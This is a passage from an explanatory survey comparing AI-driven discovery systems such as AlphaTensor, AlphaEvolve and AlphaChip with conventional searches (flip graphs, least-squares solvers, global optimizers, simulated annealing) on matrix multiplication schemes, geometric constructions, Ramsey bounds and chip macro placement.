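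Two extensions made the walks stronger. Moosbauer and Poole confined them to symmetric schemes, of which Strassen's is an example. If one swaps the row and column numbers of every c in the table, products 2, 3 and 7 contain the same three patterns of entries in rotated order, as do products 4, 5 and 6, while product 1 contains one pattern three times. A search for schemes with this symmetry would have to find only three terms instead of seven, but it would miss every scheme without the symmetry.

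The other extension links the networks for different sizes. The *format* 3×4×6 means multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×6 matrix. Adding the 12 products that the extra column needs turns a scheme for 3×4×5 into one for 3×4×6, and setting a column to zero does the reverse. Kauers and Wood call the combined network the *meta flip graph*.

### The walks overtake AlphaTensor

On 5×5 matrices mod 2, Kauers and Moosbauer's first random walks did not match AlphaTensor on their own. Walks that started from the standard method got stuck at rank 97, while AlphaTensor had found a scheme of rank 96. Those that started from AlphaTensor's scheme easily reached 95.

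Arai and colleagues removed the need for AlphaTensor's scheme in 2024. They started from the standard method for 2×2 matrices, used random walks to reduce it to rank 7, extended the result to 2×2×3, walked again, and continued through eight more formats to 5×5. They reached rank 94 with much less computing than walks from the standard 5×5 method had taken. Moosbauer and Poole's symmetric walks then reached 93, also in ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve matched that rank for 5×5 matrices in 2025.

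AlphaTensor's record of 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices mod 2 still stands, but random walks now find schemes with 47 too. Medley and colleagues use the time their program takes to find one as a speed test. Khoruzhii and colleagues applied flip graphs to matrices with special structure. They found a way to multiply a 3×3 skew-symmetric matrix (whose entries change sign when mirrored in the diagonal) by a general one using 14 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaTensor.

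Since then most of the progress has come from wider and faster searches. Kauers and Wood improved about thirty formats. In March 2026 Perminov reported better ranks for 79 formats, including 4×4×10 with 115 multiplications, which gives a slightly lower exponent than Strassen's scheme. In June Perminov's *Meta Flip Graph Meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) improved 207 of 680 formats up to 16×16×16, using a search that also combined pairs of schemes. For example, a 2×3×4 scheme of rank 20 and a 2×4×2 scheme of rank 14 normally combine into a 4×12×8 scheme with 20 × 14 = 280 multiplications. But the 2×3×4 scheme contains four pairs of terms with a shared factor. For each pair, one 2×4×4 scheme with 26 multiplications can replace two 2×4×2 schemes with 28 in total, which reduces the count for 4×12×8 to 272. In September Medley and colleagues reached 245 multiplications for 7×7 matrices mod 2,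 three fewer than the previous record, which also came from a flip graph search.

The 3×3 case offers a more direct comparison with a neural network. Mårtensson and colleagues used a neural network pipeline to produce 15,316 schemes of rank 23. Perminov compared collections by *rank pattern*, a property that equivalent schemes always share. The neural network schemes have 568 patterns, and Heule and colleagues' schemes have 387. Perminov's own searches, by flip graph and by numerical optimization, did not start from either collection, but found 62,029 patterns, including every pattern in both.

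### Who first multiplied 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications?

AlphaEvolve improved the best known rank for 14 formats. Its scheme of rank 48 for 4×4 complex matrices drew the most attention. Novikov and colleagues presented it as the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's method in this setting. Methods with fewer than Strassen's 49 multiplications already existed, but they are not sums of rank-one terms and a program cannot apply them recursively. AlphaTensor's scheme of rank 47 works only mod 2.

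AlphaEvolve's language model improved a numerical search program, which then found the scheme. It started from a standard program that fills the terms with random numbers, measures how far their sum is from the correct product, and adjusts the numbers in small steps to shrink the error. Over 15 rounds of edits, the language model added random noise, new settings for the step sizes, and a penalty that pushes the numbers towards whole and half values. When scoring a program, the verifier rounded each number to the nearest whole or half value, so that a successful scheme was exactly correct.

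An earlier numerical search had already found a scheme of the same rank. *Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares* (Kaporin, 2024) reports a 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications. The journal received the paper in March 2024, 14 months before DeepMind published AlphaEvolve. The full problem has 4,096 equations in 2,304 unknowns. Kaporin used the symmetries of matrix multiplication to cut both numbers several-fold, then solved the remaining equations over the complex numbers without a neural network, using a least squares solver, which minimizes the total squared error. *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* (Kaporin, 2024) gives the same rank for 4×4 and also rank 32 for 2×4×5. Novikov and colleagues list 33 as the best known rank for 2×4×5 and count 32 as an improvement by AlphaEvolve, so Kaporin had already reached two of the 14 new ranks.

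Some sources nevertheless credit AlphaEvolve. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* credits it with the first rank-48 scheme over the complex numbers, and the catalogue of schemes at the University of Lille calls AlphaEvolve's the original algorithm. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) credits AlphaEvolve in the text and mentions Kaporin's scheme in a footnote as a "previous similar result". Two differences between Kaporin's scheme and AlphaEvolve's may explain these attributions.

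Kaporin's scheme is a numerical solution. The check that Kaporin cites confirms it up to rounding error, while AlphaEvolve's coefficients are exact. This difference matters because methods that only approximate a matrix product can sometimes use fewer multiplications than any exact method. Still, Moran and colleagues treat Kaporin's scheme as valid over the complex numbers, so its numerical form is a weak reason to deny it priority.

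The other difference concerns matrices of real numbers, which most programs multiply. In June 2025 Dumas and colleagues turned AlphaEvolve's scheme into one with rational coefficients. Because (PAQ⁻¹)(QBR⁻¹) = P(AB)R⁻¹, a program can multiply transformed versions of A and B and then transform the result back. With the right P, Q and R, the imaginary numbers disappear from the coefficients. The new scheme works in any number system that allows division by 2. Moran and colleagues then developed a general test for such conversions and proved that Kaporin's scheme can't be converted to real coefficients in this way. Kaporin's scheme can still multiply real matrices, but the complex arithmetic makes it slower.

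Later work has built on the rational version. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) uses 48 multiplications plus 204 additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants. AlphaEvolve thus produced the more useful scheme, but Kaporin's work is good evidence that reaching rank 48 over the complex numbers did not require a neural network. However, Kaporin started from an expert's formulation that had already used symmetry to remove most of the unknowns, whereas AlphaEvolve reached 48 from a simple program.

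Epoch AI lists rank 47 over the complex numbers as an open problem and warns that somebody might solve it "merely with scaled-up compute". An AI record there would need to be compared with a search that uses the same amount of compute but no neural networks.

### The records side by side

"Ordinary numbers" in this table means whole numbers or fractions.

| Size | Number system | Rank | Method | Date |
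|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | Mod 2 | 47 | AlphaTensor | October 2022 |
| 5×5 | Mod 2 | 96 | AlphaTensor | October 2022 |
| 5×5 | Mod 2 | 95 | Flip graph from AlphaTensor's scheme (Kauers and Moosbauer) | 2022–23 |
| 5×5 | Mod 2 | 94 | Flip graph, growing from 2×2 (Arai and colleagues) | 2024 |
| 7×7 | Mod 2 | 245 | Flip graph on a graphics processor (Medley and colleagues) | September 2026 |
| 4×4 | Complex | 48 | Least squares (Kaporin) | March 2024 |
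| 4×4 | Complex | 48 | AlphaEvolve | May 2025 |
| 4×4 | Ordinary | 48 | Conversion of AlphaEvolve's scheme (Dumas and colleagues) | June 2025 |
| 5×5 | Ordinary | 93 | Flip graph with symmetry (Moosbauer and Poole); AlphaEvolve later tied | 2025 |
| About 30 formats | Mostly found mod 2, then lifted | Various | Meta flip graph (Kauers and Wood) | 2025 |
| 207 formats up to 16×16×16 | Ordinary | Various | Meta flip graph and products of schemes (Perminov) | June 2026 |

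These comparisons are between records, and nobody has run the methods with the same amount of computing. The AI systems probably had the advantage in hardware. Khoruzhii and colleagues note that numerical and reinforcement learning methods have often needed substantial computing, while random walks find competitive schemes on standard machines. Perminov has run flip graph searches on machines ranging from a 12-core laptop to a 96-core server. But the random walks had the advantage of coming later, when people already knew which ranks were possible.

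### Walks that start from AlphaEvolve's schemes

After DeepMind released AlphaEvolve's schemes, Kauers and Wood used them as starting points and found further improvements in neighbouring formats. They could use only nine of the 13 new schemes they counted, because the other four contain halves and have no mod 2 version. They then wrote versions of the search that work mod 3 and mod 5, where division by 2 is possible. These matched the best known rank in some formats but improved none. Random walks have therefore been least effective around schemes that need halves, including AlphaEvolve's 4×4 scheme, which Moran and colleagues proved has no whole-number equivalent.

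Both methods deserve credit for improvements of this kind. AlphaEvolve supplied a scheme that the walks had not reached, and walks starting from it found better schemes for nearby formats that AlphaEvolve had not found. The starting point does not have to come from a neural network, though. Kauers and Wood also started from Moosbauer and Poole's 5×5 and 6×6 schemes, which came from random walks, and again found better schemes for nearby formats. Eight of the 25 successful routes passed through a format where the walk had not matched the best known rank.

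The walks have also matched AlphaEvolve without starting from anyone else's scheme. Kauers and Wood built starting points for every format by joining two smaller schemes that their own search had found, beginning with 2×2. For 3×4×6, joining schemes for 3×4×5 and 3×4×1 gave rank 58, which the walks reduced to 56. Joining two 3×2×6 schemes gave a worse start of rank 60, but from there the walks reached 54, the rank AlphaEvolve had found.

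## How much of AlphaEvolve's gain on mathematical constructions came from the language model?

Besides its matrix schemes, DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had set records for other mathematical constructions, such as circle packings, whose quality a computer can measure. The language model's share of these gains depends on the problem. On small packing problems, general optimization software with no neural network has matched or beaten AlphaEvolve. The language model's share is less clear on larger problems, such as arranging spheres in 11 dimensions. In one experiment on such problems, a language model that wrote programs without an evolutionary loop fell short even of the records from before AlphaEvolve, but the experiment did not test a search without a neural network.

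### The problems and the size of the gains

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor at DeepMind, became known for its work on *cap sets*. A cap set is a set of points, no three on a line, in a grid with three positions in each dimension. Lines that leave one side of the grid come back in on the opposite side. In two dimensions the grid has nine points and the largest cap set has four, but in high dimensions nobody knows the largest size. FunSearch evolved programs that built larger cap sets than any known before. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts this among the first language-model-driven results on open problems.

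AlphaEvolve went on to other constructions, including the circle packing described earlier. Another was the Heilbronn problem of placing 11 points in a triangle of area 1 so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve also worked on the *kissing number*, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the number is six, because six coins fit around a seventh. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known count from 592 to 593.

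The *Ramsey number* R(r,s) is the smallest number of points at which every network contains either r points that are all linked or s points with no links between them. For example, any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Five people in a ring who know only their neighbours include neither, so R(3,3) is 6. A single network of 60 points that avoids both patterns proves that R(r,s) is at least 61.

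AlphaEvolve relied more on the strength of its language model than FunSearch did. Georgiev and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which FunSearch evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, used millions of samples from small models and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve evolved whole files, needed only thousands of samples and benefited from stronger models. FunSearch's model thus seems to have mainly supplied working variations.

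Most of the gains were small. Gideoni and colleagues list nine AlphaEvolve problems. On seven of them, the new record improved on the old one by less than 1%, and the largest gain of the nine was about 1.4%. Any improvement counts as a record in mathematics, but with margins this narrow, a modest difference in setup can easily decide a comparison.

### Unmodified solvers on three of the problems

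Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, gave three of AlphaEvolve's problems to unmodified versions of Xpress and SCIP, the global optimization solvers mentioned earlier. For packing n circles into a square of side 1, where circle i has its centre at (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, the mathematical model is short:

Maximize r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, subject to

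- rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ for every circle i
- (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for every pair of circles i and j
- 0 ≤ rᵢ ≤ ½ for every circle i

The first line keeps each circle inside the square. The second keeps circles from overlapping by requiring the distance between two centres to be at least the sum of the radii. For radii of 0.1 and 0.2, the squared distance must be at least 0.09. To allow any rectangle with a perimeter of 4, one adds a variable α for the width and replaces the two upper limits of 1 with α and 2 − α. The solver then runs as before, whereas a search program written for squares often needs rewriting.

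The second problem is to arrange points so that the ratio of the largest distance between any two to the smallest is as small as possible. Scaling the arrangement does not change this ratio, so the model fixes the smallest distance at 1 and minimizes the largest. The third problem is to pack hexagons with sides of 1, which may be rotated freely, into the smallest possible larger hexagon. This model is harder, with 12 extra variables for each pair of hexagons, whose values prove that the two do not overlap.

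| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | Solvers | Solvers' margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance ratio, 16 points in the plane | Lower | 12.88927 | 12.88924 | 0.0002% |
| Squared distance ratio, 14 points in space | Lower | 4.16585 | 4.16578 | 0.002% |
| Sum of radii, 32 circles in a square | Higher | 2.93794 | 2.93957 | 0.06% |
| Side of outer hexagon, 11 hexagons | Lower | 3.93010 | 3.92485 | 0.13% |
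| Side of outer hexagon, 12 hexagons | Lower | 3.94192 | 3.94165 | 0.007% |

These margins are tiny, but the solvers also reproduced all of AlphaEvolve's gain over earlier work, so the records on these problems did not require a language model. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) reports that the best human packing of 12 hexagons had an outer side of 4.0000. AlphaEvolve cut that by about 1.5%, and the solvers cut it slightly more, using default settings and often within minutes.

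The result does not extend far beyond the three problems that the solvers handled. Those problems have compact models with continuous variables, the kind such solvers are designed for. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in all, and Berthold and colleagues did not try kissing numbers, Heilbronn triangles or any of the problems about functions and sets of whole numbers.

Two of the authors, Timo Berthold and Imre Pólik, also have a commercial interest, as they are directors at FICO, which sells Xpress. The other three co-wrote the report on SCIP's latest version. In *What GenAI Taught Us About the Future of Global Optimization* (INFORMS, 2026), an article for operations researchers, Berthold and Pólik urge practitioners to adopt solvers of this kind. The group checked every packing with AlphaEvolve's own validation code, so the packings are not in doubt. The commercial interest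 is more likely to have affected which problems they chose.

Berthold and Pólik also count the bounds a solver provides as an advantage over AlphaEvolve's programs. But the paper with the packing results omits them for lack of space, so it does not show how close the new packings are to the best possible.

### Sampling programs with no selection

Gideoni and colleagues also compared their two sampling baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, spending $20 per problem on each method. ShinkaEvolve made 500 to 800 attempts using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two cheaper Gemini models, while both baselines used only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The baseline that shows the model earlier programs, here called sequential sampling, asked for 20 programs a round and included three random working programs from the previous round in each prompt.

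| Problem (and whether lower or higher is better) | What the search chooses | Old record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 3 coefficients | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 22 coordinates | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Squared distance ratio, 16 points (lower) | 32 coordinates | 12.890 | 12.88927 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
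| 26 circles in a square (higher) | 78 numbers | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | Thousands of coordinates | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | Step function of any length | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | Step function of any length | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
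| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower) | Step function of any length | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | Set of any size | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and AlphaEvolve on two. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but probably much larger, so matching or beating it on four problems for $20 each is a strong result.

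The four are the first four rows of the table and have the fewest unknowns. On the other five, sequential sampling did not reach even the old record. Small problems with a fixed number of unknowns seem to have a best achievable value that any decent search can find. On the distance ratio, for example, the two solvers, both sampling methods and ShinkaEvolve all reached the same value to within rounding. AlphaEvolve does lead on the large problems, but this experiment cannot separate the effects of its loop, its budget and the expert knowledge its users supplied.

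ShinkaEvolve's scores are uncertain because its results vary from run to run, and Gideoni and colleagues ran it only once per problem to limit the cost. Its standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known score, a hint to put larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and recommended optimization routines. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in three of three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a plain description of the problem. The baselines did worse with the standard prompt than with the plain one, perhaps because it was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. Gideoni and colleagues therefore gave every method the same plain prompt in the main comparison.

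### A better formulation beat every search

The first row of the table, the uncertainty inequality, is the analysis problem mentioned earlier, where a wider search space helped every method. It concerns a function f and its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Both must be symmetric around zero and no greater than zero at zero. Let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. The product of A(f) and the same distance for the transform is always at least some constant C, so the two distances cannot both be small. Nobody knows C exactly, but any valid function gives an upper limit on it.

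Earlier mathematicians had searched among functions of the form

f(x) = [α₀H₀(z) + α₁H₄(z) + α₂H₈(z) + α₃H₁₂(z)] · exp(−πx²), with z = √(2π)·x,

where the H's are a standard sequence called the Hermite polynomials. Each such function is its own Fourier transform, so the limit on C is simply A(f)². Only the coefficients α remain to be chosen. The mathematicians' best limit was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve used the same formulation and reached 0.3521, as did all three methods in Gideoni's test.

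Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms instead of four. They also rescaled the polynomials, because the usual version has huge leading coefficients that cause numerical errors. All three methods now reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The new formulation, which no AI system proposed, improved the limit by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

Shrinking the search space had the reverse effect. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods packed 26 circles with a sum of radii of 2.514, compared with about 2.636 without the limit. With step functions limited to ten steps, all three reached the same value, 0.3824, on Erdős' problem, and their results on the second autocorrelation inequality were within 0.001 of one another.

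### Where the search method mattered

The sampling baselines failed most clearly on the kissing number. Both stopped at 438, well short of the old record of 592, and ShinkaEvolve did worse. Gideoni and colleagues explain that a language model usually writes the list of sphere positions directly and, at least at first, does not extend known constructions. Since two different methods stopped at exactly 438, both were probably reproducing a standard arrangement.

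A follow-up, *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (Gideoni and Gal, 2026), used OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B and allowed 5,000 programs per problem. Independent sampling reached 348 spheres, sequential sampling reached 566, and a new selection method reached 582. The new method generates a batch of programs and picks one to build on, giving more weight to programs that score higher and that the model was less likely to write. If two programs score equally well and the model was 100 times less likely to write one of them, that one gets 100 times the weight.

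This method matched or beat both baselines on all nine problems. Selection can evidently help, which qualifies the earlier finding that simple sampling is enough. But even the best result was ten spheres short of the old record.

Part of AlphaEvolve's remaining lead may come from how it stores progress. In the search mode that Georgiev and colleagues used, each new program starts from the best construction found so far. Gideoni's sequential baseline passed on programs but not constructions, and each program could run for at most five minutes. An experiment on the first autocorrelation inequality fits this explanation. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve could beat the published record with a cheap model for a few dollars in model fees, although it needed about twice as many calls as with a stronger model that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. A better language model was therefore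 not essential on this problem, but on the harder Nikodym problem, described below, the cheap model did not find the most elaborate constructions.

### Agent scaffolds and machine learning competitions

Gideoni and colleagues also tried a task with noisy scores, designing agent scaffolds, which are programs that make several calls to a language model and combine the results to answer a question. They used two evolutionary systems (ShinkaEvolve and ADAS) and independent sampling to design scaffolds for problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. All three methods picked scaffolds that scored well on the 2024 questions but more than ten percentage points worse on the 2025 questions. On the 2025 questions, all of them scored lower than a scaffold that needs no search and just asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer.

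The main reason was chance. A search that tries dozens of scaffolds on about 90 answers each tends to select one that scored well by luck. After ten repeat evaluations, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling, which is essentially no difference. Re-testing the top fifth of candidates more thoroughly before choosing let independent sampling find a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

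In the ten machine learning competitions described earlier, each method had 24 hours and one graphics processor. Sequential sampling and the specialized system AIDE each reached medal level in five competitions, and independent sampling in three. First attempts almost always crashed, so the baselines needed an added step here that repeatedly debugs a program until it runs. Feedback from error messages was therefore essential, but selection by score was not.

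### What an expert with standard tools could have done

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, concede that human experts could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements with traditional computing or theory. They claim that the system's advantage is scale, because setting up a problem took a few hours on average, and they expect that an equivalent traditional setup, starting without prior knowledge or code, would take significantly longer. On this view, the language model saves expert time even when an expert could have found the same result. The solver results do not refute this, although a specialist would hardly need more than a few hours to write an optimization model as short as the one for circles.

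But AlphaEvolve worked best with an expert in charge, whose advice almost always improved its results significantly. In the Nikodym problem, for example, the aim is to find a small set of points in a q × q grid such that every grid point lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without saying how, and it eventually found several sets that did so. Anyone who runs a baseline after a record is published has the same kind of hint.

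Some of AlphaEvolve's programs give constructions for many sizes of a problem, whereas a solver would give an answer for one size at a time. One example concerns *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction. For three-dimensional grids with p points per side, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that builds a Kakeya set with ¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛ points whenever p is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 grid points. Two other Google systems then helped to prove such formulas, in one instance producing a proof that a computer could check.

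The advance over earlier work was modest, since the two largest terms match the best previous construction. Georgiev and colleagues say that classical numerical experiments might have found AlphaEvolve's similar construction in four dimensions, though it would have taken a lot of time. Still, the language model is more likely to have contributed to a general formula than to a slightly denser packing, because finding a formula means recognizing a pattern and expressing it as a short program.

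### A standard search loop with evolved parts

Kravatskiy and colleagues combine the two approaches in ImprovEvolve. AlphaEvolve usually has a language model write a complete program, while ImprovEvolve has it write three functions: one creates a starting arrangement, one improves an arrangement, and one disturbs it by a given amount. A fixed loop runs these functions using an established method called basin-hopping. It creates several arrangements, improves each and keeps the best. Then it repeatedly disturbs the current arrangement, improves the result and keeps it if it is no worse. The disturbances start large, to escape from mediocre arrangements, and become small.

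This gave an outer side of 3.9245 for 11 hexagons, compared with 3.9249 for the solvers and 3.9301 for AlphaEvolve. The evolved program also set records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons, although the language model had worked only on 11. With the same time limits, GigaEvo, a system that evolves complete programs, reached 3.9296 for 11 hexagons, and its program produced overlapping hexagons when run on 12.

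These results favour the hybrid over plain code evolution, but they are weaker evidence about the network's contribution. GigaEvo also uses a language model, so the comparison tests the division of labour rather than the effect of having one. ImprovEvolve's lead over the solvers is about 0.01%. For 14 hexagons, its program only equalled the old human record until an expert edited the code, after which it matched the solvers. The main edit replaced the program's local optimizer with another standard one, which OpenEvolve had also settled on for circles.

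People and machines have both raised the record for the second autocorrelation inequality. The score measures how flat a function becomes when combined with itself, and 1 would be perfectly flat. AlphaEvolve's first result raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962. A human result later in 2025 reached 0.9414, the largest single gain in the series. AlphaEvolve then reached 0.9610 with an irregular step function of 50,000 steps. ImprovEvolve reached 0.9512 on its own, and 0.9626 after an expert modified its program to start from AlphaEvolve's solution.

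### Ramsey bounds and earlier hand-designed searches

The Ramsey results are the strongest evidence that AlphaEvolve improves on older computer searches, because people have worked on these numbers with purpose-built programs for decades. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to raise the lower bounds for nine Ramsey numbers. Five rose by one, such as R(3,13) from 60 to 61. The other four rose by three to six, the most being R(4,19), from 213 to 219. AlphaEvolve also matched every Ramsey number whose exact value is known.

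The evolved programs search without a neural network and have a lot in common with older search programs. For R(4,13), AlphaEvolve's program starts from the same kind of algebraic network as the previous record holder's, but uses its own search rules where the earlier program used simulated annealing. The program for R(3,13) does use annealing. It builds a network with a regular cyclic pattern, then adds one point at a time and anneals the links, putting a higher penalty on whichever forbidden pattern is more common at that moment. The language model contributed by choosing and combining such parts, drawing on what mathematicians had published. In the two smallest cases, it reproduced the known networks from memory.

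Choosing the parts well evidently mattered, since each evolved program seemed to work only for its own Ramsey number, even when run for a long time on others. People had designed a new search for each handful of cases, and AlphaEvolve automated that work. But Nagda and colleagues compare the designs of the old and new searches, not their results with the same amount of computing. Several older records were set between 2006 and 2020, and many came with no published algorithm. An old annealing program on current hardware might also have improved a record by one or two.

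A similar project had even fewer earlier results to compare with. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the Zarankiewicz problem, which asks how many ones fit into a grid of zeros and ones if no three rows and three columns may intersect entirely in ones. For $15 to $30 per grid size, OpenEvolve found constructions that settled three exact values and gave lower bounds for 41 more sizes. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had published explicit lower bounds for these sizes, so any valid construction would have set a record.

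The OpenEvolve experiments included no search without a language model. After noticing that some evolved programs relied heavily on random search, the researchers instructed the model not to reduce the method to that. This may have led to better programs, but it also removed the candidates closest to a baseline. Seven further grid sizes had known answers, and OpenEvolve reached the optimum for four. Since it missed the other three, an ordinary annealing program could probably reach some of its 41 new bounds.

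## Did reinforcement learning beat simulated annealing at laying out chips?

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) reported that a Google team's neural network could lay out parts of a chip in under six hours. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. They said that its layouts matched or beat those that human experts take months to produce, and that it also beat simulated annealing. On public test chips, however, a carefully written annealing program now usually scores better than Google's system, since named AlphaChip, and uses far less computing. Google's evidence that AlphaChip beats human engineers comes mostly from its own chips, which outsiders cannot check.

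The dispute has been harder to settle than the ones over sorting and matrix multiplication because no method of checking a chip layout is both fast and exact.

### What macro placement involves

A block of a modern chip contains up to a few hundred *macros*, which are large components such as memories, and millions of *standard cells*, which are tiny logic gates. Macro placement means choosing a position for every macro, without overlaps, so that the cells and wires will fit well. Design software then places the cells and routes the wires.

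Engineers judge the result by its power use, area and timing. For timing, they measure how late signals arrive. *Worst negative slack* is the delay of the latest signal, and *total negative slack* adds up the delays. Measuring all this takes commercial design software, which can need up to 72 hours for one layout, while reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of scored layouts. The search therefore minimizes a *proxy cost* that a computer can calculate almost instantly:

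proxy cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

To estimate wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around the points that a wire must connect, and adds its width and height. For points at (2, 3), (7, 4) and (5, 9), the rectangle is 5 wide and 6 high, so the estimate is 11. Density is the average fullness of the most crowded tenth of the grid squares, and congestion estimates how heavily wires use the busiest squares. These details come from *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). The group, at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), had to reverse-engineer the calculation because Google had released that part of its code only in compiled form. The weights were also unclear, because the *Nature* paper gives 0.01 for both, Google's released code used 0.5 for λ and 1 for γ, and Google engineers advised the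 UCSD group to use 0.5 for both.

The proxy cost does not include timing. The UCSD group measured how much this matters in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They ran 30 AlphaChip layouts of one chip, all with a low proxy cost, through the full design software. Their rank correlations imply that the layout with the lower proxy cost in any pair had shorter final wires about 70% of the time and used less power about 66% of the time. It had better timing only 53% to 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

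AlphaChip's developers had answered an earlier version of this test in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). They pointed out that machine learning often relies on weakly correlated proxies, and that the test left out layouts with a high proxy cost. Leaving them out probably does weaken the correlation. But a search chooses among good layouts in its final hours, so the correlation among those layouts matters most.

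### Google's method and its baselines

AlphaChip treats placement as a game, much as AlphaDev treats writing sorting programs. On each turn the network puts one macro, largest first, on a square of a grid. It takes the list of connections as input and gives a probability to every square that is not already too full. Once all the macros are in place, a simple physical model positions clusters of standard cells, treating connections as springs that pull components together. The network gets a reward only after this step, and the reward is higher when the proxy cost is lower.

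The network can be trained on other blocks before it lays out a new one, which is called *pre-training*. For their main results, Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's TPU chips, then fine-tuned it for up to six hours on each of five new blocks.

AlphaChip's layouts for these five blocks were compared with the TPU engineers' own layouts and with those from RePlAce, an academic program that spreads components out as if they were electric charges. RePlAce's layouts for three of the blocks missed the timing or congestion limits. AlphaChip's worst negative slack was better than the engineers' on all five blocks and its wires were shorter on three, but its total negative slack was worse on three.

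"A graph placement methodology for fast chip design" compared annealing with AlphaChip only on the proxy measures. Its annealer swapped, shifted or mirrored macros, and ran 80 times with different settings for 18 hours each. The best results had, on average, 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's. Annealing used 2,880 CPU-hours and AlphaChip used 1,920, counting one graphics processor as ten CPUs.

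That seems to favor annealing, but it leaves out pre-training, which took about 19,200 CPU-hours at the same rate. A company that lays out many chips can spread this computing time over all of them, which someone with only one chip can't do.

### Stronger annealing

*Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement* (2022), by a second group inside Google, compared the two methods on 20 private TPU blocks and 17 public IBM circuits. The group gave the annealer two more kinds of move and a sensible starting layout, and gave both methods equal computing resources. The annealer then typically beat reinforcement learning on the same proxy cost, in less time. Igor Markov, who co-wrote the paper, describes the work in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), an article in *Communications of the ACM*.

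Google did not approve the paper for publication. According to Goldie and colleagues, an internal committee decided in 2022 that the experiments did not support its conclusions. They also say they gave the committee short scripts with which reinforcement learning beat the stronger annealer. Outsiders cannot check either account on the TPU blocks.

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues tested Google's released code on three openly available designs, the Ariane processor (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool Group (324), using older 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre technology. Their annealer, based on Google's internal one, ran 320 copies in parallel for 12.5 hours. According to Markov, a commercial program from Cadence did best, followed by annealing and then Google's code. Goldie and colleagues point out that Google's code did beat RePlAce.

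Markov cross-checks the two studies without adding new experiments, and argues that AlphaChip's design limits its performance. AlphaChip places macros one at a time on a coarse grid and cannot move them afterwards, while annealing can move any macro at any point. Markov also argues that Google misused RePlAce by giving it cells already grouped into clusters. Mirhoseini and colleagues had reported that the clusters improved RePlAce's results.

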